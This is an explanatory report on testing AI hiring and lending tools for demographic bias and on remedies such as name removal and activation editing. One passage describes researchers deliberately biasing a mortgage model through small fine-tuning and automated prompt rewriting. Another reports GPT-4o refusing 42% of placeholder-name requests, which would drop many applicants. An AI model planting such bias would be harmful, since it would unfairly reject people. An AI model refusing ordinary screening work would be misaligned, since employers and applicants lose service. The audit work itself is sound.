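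Whether to require publication of results is harder to decide than whether to require testing. When US lenders share results only with their examiners, borrowers don't see them. New York requires employers to publish results, and many may have avoided producing any. Legal protection for employers that publish honestly and then fix the problems they find might ease this conflict, but Wright and colleagues note that no federal body has offered it. Such protection would also give people the system wrongly rejected less chance of compensation, even though they would learn about the gap from the audit.

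## What finds a gap sooner, and what reduces it

An employer can test whether its screening tool responds to applicants' race or sex by sending test applications through it the week it is installed, without waiting for a lawsuit or a city audit. Finding a gap in error rates takes longer, because somebody has to work out the correct decisions first.

### A test that an employer can run

The employer runs a correspondence audit on past applications for the job, changing one cue to the applicant's group at a time. It sends every version through the full live system: the current model, the real prompt, any step that removes names, and the threshold that decides who advances. Testing with a bare prompt can miss gaps, since Karvonen and Marks found some that appeared only once the prompt described the company. Staff should tag the test files so that they are removed before a recruiter sees them.

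Names are the obvious cue to vary. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for others. A language model read 30 sample applications, suggested details that might sway a decision, and wrote matched versions to test them. Across seven models, the hiring gaps ranged from about 3 to 5 percentage points and favoured women and Black candidates. The search also found cues that few auditors would have listed. One model favoured Spanish speakers by 4 points, and Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 points more often when the applicant belonged to a minority religion. The researchers were looking for hidden influences, so they discarded any cue that a model often cited in its reasoning. An employer should keep those cues in its test, because they also affect who gets hired.

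Suppose that in $b$ pairs only the group A version advances, and in $c$ pairs only the group B version does. With $n$ pairs,

$$\text{gap} = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

where $z$ is the number of standard errors between the result and zero. If $b$ is 60 and $c$ is 30 in 1,000 pairs, the gap is 3 points and $z$ is about 3.2, well past the usual mark of 1.96. An employer that checks twenty cues should divide the usual 5% risk of a false alarm by twenty. One that looks at the results early also needs a stricter mark. Under the rule that Arcuschin and colleagues used, a single cue would have to reach 3.92 after a quarter of the pairs, 2.77 after half and 1.96 at the end. By stopping early when a result was clear or hopeless, they saved about a third of the model calls.

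Finding no gap means little unless the test could have detected one. The employer can check this by adding a known gap to a copy of the results. If it switches 30 of the 1,000 group B decisions from "advance" to "reject", the analysis should report a gap 3 percentage points wider. A tougher check subtracts a fixed amount from every group B score before applying the threshold. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, this kind of check showed that the triage rankings reliably detected only gaps of 0.25 places or more.

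The employer should also measure how much the output varies for reasons unrelated to group, by running the same file twice and by swapping two names from the same group. *Instability Floors* (2026), a design for auditing medical systems, includes three such comparisons and counts only the part of a demographic difference that exceeds the largest of them. Its second safeguard seems less wise. Doctors are known to undertreat Black patients' pain, so the design treats an audit as invalid for that purpose if it finds no such gap in a model. Young and Matthews found no such gap in 17 models, and under this rule an audit that correctly found no gap would be treated as invalid. A planted gap avoids this problem because the tester knows it is there.

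The employer then repeats the test with other question formats (a rating, a yes-or-no decision and a ranking), each with and without a written explanation. Explanations can hide a gap, as they did for some of Karvonen and Marks's models, but Tan and colleagues found that they may also widen one. The format the employer actually uses matters most, but the others show whether a finding of no gap would hold if the prompt changed slightly.

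Results need to be broken down by race and sex together, because a breakdown by race alone can miss gaps. In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, the hiring-software company Eightfold reports that DeepSeek R1's lowest impact ratio was 0.809 by race, just above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8, and 0.620 by race and sex combined. Some of that drop is probably chance, since the lowest of fourteen ratios will usually be lower than the lowest of seven. A paired test is less affected by this problem.

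Finally, the employer reruns all the tests after each change to the model, the prompt or the threshold. Tripathy and Buckmann started with a model that showed no racial gap in mortgage decisions and made it consistently biased by training fewer than 6,000 adjustable numbers in one layer. They also had a second language model keep rewriting the prompt until applicants with Black names did significantly worse, and the prompt didn't need to include an instruction to treat them worse. These were deliberate attacks, but an employer that trains a model on its own hiring records could introduce a similar bias by accident. Eightfold put the cost of GPT-4o at about $10.50 per 1,000 applications, so rerunning a test with 1,000 pairs would have cost about $21.

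None of this measures an error-rate gap. To measure one, the employer needs material with known answers, such as human-transcribed interview recordings of speakers with different accents and dialects. It can then count the system's mistakes for each group.

### OpenAI's study of users' names

Developers can also test on real users' messages. Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024), in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, studied whether ChatGPT answers people differently depending on their names, which were available to it in about 15% of chats at the time. The researchers worked at OpenAI, so they had access to conversations that outsiders can't see.

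"First-Person Fairness in Chatbots" describes a test in which researchers took the opening message of a real chat and generated new answers to it under different user names, say Mary and then John. A second model, GPT-4o, read both answers and judged whether giving one to a woman and the other to a man would reflect a harmful stereotype. At first it called nearly any difference harmful, even when the researchers swapped which answer went to the woman and which to the man. They fixed this by hiding which answer went with which name and making the model work out the match.

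Chatbots vary their answers anyway, so some pairs will look like stereotypes by luck. The researchers therefore subtracted the pairs that ran the opposite way:

$$\text{net rate} = P(\text{stereotyped pair}) - P(\text{reversed pair})$$

If Mary and John each had an even chance of getting advice about teaching or engineering, a quarter of pairs would fit the stereotype and a quarter would reverse it, so the net rate would be zero.

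The private data consisted of 1.1 million English messages from ChatGPT Plus users. Software first removed personal details, and the researchers used only chats whose settings allowed such analysis. GPT-4o read the messages and returned totals and short, general descriptions. Human raters checked its judgements using only chats from two public collections.

For every model newer than GPT-3.5 Turbo, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% in a random sample of chats and below 1% in each of 66 common tasks. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate exceeded 2% when users asked for a story. Answer quality didn't differ significantly by sex or race. GPT-4o's ratings correlated well with human ratings on gender (0.86) but poorly on differences between Hispanic and White users (0.34), so the racial results are less reliable.

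The study also found that stereotypes were roughly 3 to 12 times rarer in models after reinforcement learning, a late part of post-training, than before it. Wang and colleagues, however, found that post-training made hiring preferences larger. Both findings can be right because the first study counted stereotypes in answers to users, while Wang and colleagues counted choices between applicants.

That difference is also why the 0.1% figure can't be used to estimate bias in decisions about people. Someone asking for help with her own résumé isn't competing for a place, and the name in the study was the user's, whereas in hiring it is the applicant's. The study changed only names, not users' spelling, dialect or choice of topic, so it can't detect worse answers to people who write differently. Outsiders can't repeat the study on the same chats, but they can copy its design. An employer could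 similarly have a model compare the summaries its hiring tool writes, without giving an auditor the applicants' files.

### Auditing each decision

Group figures don't identify which applicants a system treated unfairly. In August 2026 an independent researcher proposed a check on every decision. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, scores each applicant twice, once as she is and once with race, sex and age set to the values of the advantaged group. If $x$ is her application and $x_0$ the altered one,

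$$\Delta = s(x) - s(x_0)$$

A negative $\Delta$ means her group membership lowered her score. The system flags her case for human review if the two scores fall on different sides of the threshold.

Barach tried this on two simple statistical models, one trained on US census records to predict high incomes and the other on the COMPAS crime data. In the census test, changing the protected details would have reversed 8.0% of decisions. In 0.9% of all decisions, the model had rejected someone who would have advanced if those details were changed. A reviewer who ranked cases by the size of $\Delta$ and read the top 5% would find 55% of those people, compared with 6% for a reviewer who picked cases by group membership.

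That comparison makes the method look better than it is, because Barach defined a wrongly rejected person as one whose result changes on rescoring, and the rescoring already produces a complete list of them. The test shows that $\Delta$ ranks that list fairly well, but not that the people on it deserved to advance.

Automatically reversing every flagged decision raised the impact ratio for women from 0.08 to 0.45. The ratio stayed far below 0.8 because education and working hours also differ between the sexes. Most of the reversals rejected people the model had advanced, and on Barach's figures the correction would have cut the share of people advanced from 12.8% to about 6.6%. Barach recommends human review instead of automatic correction.

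A language model would be harder to audit this way. The census records have a field for sex that a program can change, while a résumé may reveal sex through many different phrases. A language model can also give different answers to the same input, so the employer would have to score each version several times before attributing a difference in scores to the cue. Barach did not test a language model or any system in use.

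### What each remedy can reach

Hiding or canceling a group cue, such as a name, can shrink a counterfactual gap, but it doesn't help a person whose dialect the system misinterprets, because the system will misinterpret it just as badly without her name.

| Remedy | Counterfactual gap | Error-rate gap | Who can apply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction not to discriminate | Sometimes smaller | Little reason to expect a change | Anyone who writes the prompt |
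| Removing names | Removes the part due to names | No help with misread language | Deployer |
| Separate thresholds | Offsets an average penalty | Evens out one kind of error, may add another | Deployer, at legal risk |
| Editing activations | Large reductions in open models | Early evidence only | Whoever runs the model itself |
| Better transcripts, more training text in the dialect | Little direct effect | Acts on the cause | Deployer for transcripts, developer for training |

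#### Instructions not to discriminate

The cheapest remedy is a sentence in the prompt, and the best early evidence for it came from Anthropic. Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, had a language model write 70 kinds of yes-or-no decision, from approving a loan to granting parole. They varied the person's age, race and gender to make 9,450 prompts for Claude 2.0. If $p$ is the model's probability of answering "yes" for one person and $p_0$ its probability for an otherwise identical White man of 60, the discrimination score is

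$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} - \log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}$$

Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and people who weren't White, and disfavoured people over 60. The researchers then tried adding various statements to the prompts. Two of the most effective were a warning that discrimination is illegal and a request to decide as if the personal details were blacked out. With these, the average bias score fell to about 0.15, while the model's decisions still correlated at about 0.92 with its original ones. A score of 0.15 turns a 50% chance of "yes" into about 54%, so some of the gap remained.

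This remedy has worked poorly in later studies. Karvonen and Marks included such an instruction in all their prompts, and gaps still appeared once the prompts were realistic. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) gave five models 60 résumés in the standard Japanese format, each under 12 female and 12 male names. The résumés scored 0.16 points out of ten higher under female names. An instruction to disregard name and gender reduced the gap to 0.14, a change too small to distinguish from chance, though they tested only one wording of the instruction.

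In lending, instructions to be fair sometimes made disparities worse. Agarwal and colleagues counted the combinations of model, state and group in which the model gave "other" as its reason for denial significantly more often for minority neighbourhoods. Adding a mild request to be fair to the ordinary prompt raised the count from 20 to 35. An instruction can also change decisions for everyone. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a prompt asking for reasons, meant to reduce bias, made models up to 40% less likely to hire a candidate and didn't consistently narrow the gap between men and women.

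Results were better on *ImplicitBBQ*, a set of multiple-choice questions, where a safety instruction cut bias by 59% on average, though by much less in some models than others. However, multiple-choice questions are very different from an employer's prompt. The outlook is poor for bias based on language, since the two models in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) marked down informal and non-standard English despite an explicit instruction not to.

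An employer may as well include an instruction, since adding one takes almost no effort. But the employer shouldn't count it as a safeguard until they have tested it themselves and found an effect.

#### Removing names

Names accounted for nearly all of the gap in the Japanese experiment. When Hoffstedde and colleagues removed them with a privacy filter, the advantage for women almost disappeared, which was inevitable because the male and female versions were now the same text. The models still gave different scores to about 17% of these identical pairs, a useful measure of how often their scores vary when the text does not.

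GPT-4o unexpectedly refused 42% of requests in which a placeholder had replaced the name, so the researchers had to leave the model out of that comparison. An employer that replaced names this way without testing the effect could lose a large share of its applicants at the first step.

Removing names from real résumés leaves other cues, such as languages and hobbies, from which models can infer a person's group. Eightfold stripped names and contact details from about 10,000 real applications, and eight of the nine general models it tested still had an impact ratio by race below 0.8. The remaining cues could explain these low ratios, but so could real differences in experience between the groups.

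#### Separate thresholds

If a model marks group B down by 0.1 standard deviations, lowering B's threshold by the same amount cancels the penalty exactly. A lower threshold helps less when the model is less accurate for B. In the made-up hiring system at the start, the model selected 80% of the qualified people in A but only 60% in B, and it selected 20% of the unqualified people in each group. If scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, a threshold low enough to select 80% of the qualified people in B also selects 40% of the unqualified. Qualified people in both groups then have the same chance of being selected, but only two thirds of those selected from B are qualified, compared with four fifths from A.

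Setting a different threshold for each group is also the legally riskiest remedy in US hiring. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars employers from adjusting scores or using different cut-offs on employment-related tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It is debatable whether a model's rating counts as such a test. Even if it doesn't, a written policy of using a lower threshold for one race could be evidence in a disparate-treatment claim by someone of another race. Changing a single threshold for everyone is safer and can shrink a gap considerably, but it leaves the employer with more people to interview or fewer to choose from.

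#### Editing the model's activations

Karvonen and Marks tried to stop the model from using race and sex at all, by changing its activations as it reads.

They first ran the model on the invented decision scenarios from Tamkin and colleagues. At each layer, or stage of processing, they averaged the activations for each group to get $r_+$ and $r_-$. The difference between these averages points in the direction that separates the groups. They divided each number in this difference by its usual spread, so that a few large values wouldn't dominate, then scaled the result to length one to get the direction $u$.

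The next step finds the midpoint between the groups along $u$:

$$b = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\langle r_+, u\rangle + \langle r_-, u\rangle\right)$$

Here $\langle r, u\rangle$ measures how far $r$ lies along the direction. When the model later reads a real résumé, the method moves every activation $v$ to that midpoint:

$$v' = v - \left(\langle v, u\rangle - b\right)u$$

Suppose the averages for two groups lie at 2 and 6 along $u$. The method moves activations at 2.5 and 5.5 to the midpoint, 4. It doesn't change the components perpendicular to $u$, so the activations retain information about the applicant's skills. The method repeats this for race and sex, at every layer and for every token.

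In four open models, the gaps fell below 2.5 points in every setting, including the test in which a college was the only cue, and usually fell below 1. Overall approval rates changed by at most 1.8 points. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small, 0.5 for Gemma 2, and 1.1 and 3.7 for the two Gemma 3 models. A cruder edit that set the direction to zero left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

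The evidence for this edit is the strongest for any of these remedies, but few employers could use it today because it requires access to the model's internal workings, which companies such as OpenAI and Google don't give their customers. The edit covered only the two contrasts in the audit, and an exam score doesn't measure how well a model picks staff. In medicine, the edit could do harm by hiding a patient's sex from the model when the diagnosis depends on it.

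#### When the system misreads people

Similar edits might help with dialect. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), researchers shifted the activations of six models to reduce their preference for standard English over African American English. The preference fell by between 7% and 21%, more than with instructions or extra training, but most of it remained. The researchers measured which wording the models gave a higher probability, so the drop doesn't show that the models answered more questions correctly.

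*On Optimal Steering to Achieve Exact Fairness* (2025) targets errors directly. A model reads short biographies and names each person's profession, and the edit is meant to make it recognise, say, female surgeons as reliably as male ones. This requires biographies labelled with the correct professions, and an employer rarely has comparable labels for its own applicants.

Employers can act earlier with simpler fixes, such as having a person transcribe an interview when the software transcribes it poorly, or letting applicants correct their own transcripts. D.K. says she asked Intuit for something close to the first. Both fixes take staff or applicant time, but neither requires anyone to know an applicant's race or disability.

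### Whether a tested tool can be fairer than people

Vendors often argue that a tool built for hiring can be fairer than a general model, and imply that it can also be fairer than a recruiter. Eightfold's study supports the first claim. The lowest impact ratio by race was 0.957 for its own product, Match Score, and between 0.640 and 0.809 for the general models. Match Score was also more accurate, ranking a successful applicant above an unsuccessful one 85% of the time, against 77% for the best general model. But GPT-4o had a better impact ratio by sex, at 0.997 to Match Score's 0.933.

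The study's main limitation is that it included no human screeners. Eightfold, which sells Match Score, also chose the data from its own audit records. The study counted applicants as successful if employers had interviewed them, made them an offer or hired them. If recruiters saw Match Score's ratings while making those choices, the accuracy measure favored the product. The study also set every threshold at the median score, and a stricter threshold could change the ratios.

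The evidence against human screening comes from correspondence experiments, such as those Wang and colleagues compared with their models' choices. In that rough comparison, employers penalised disabled applicants much more heavily than the models did. A tested tool could therefore plausibly treat these applicants better than the average employer does, provided it can recognise their speech accurately.
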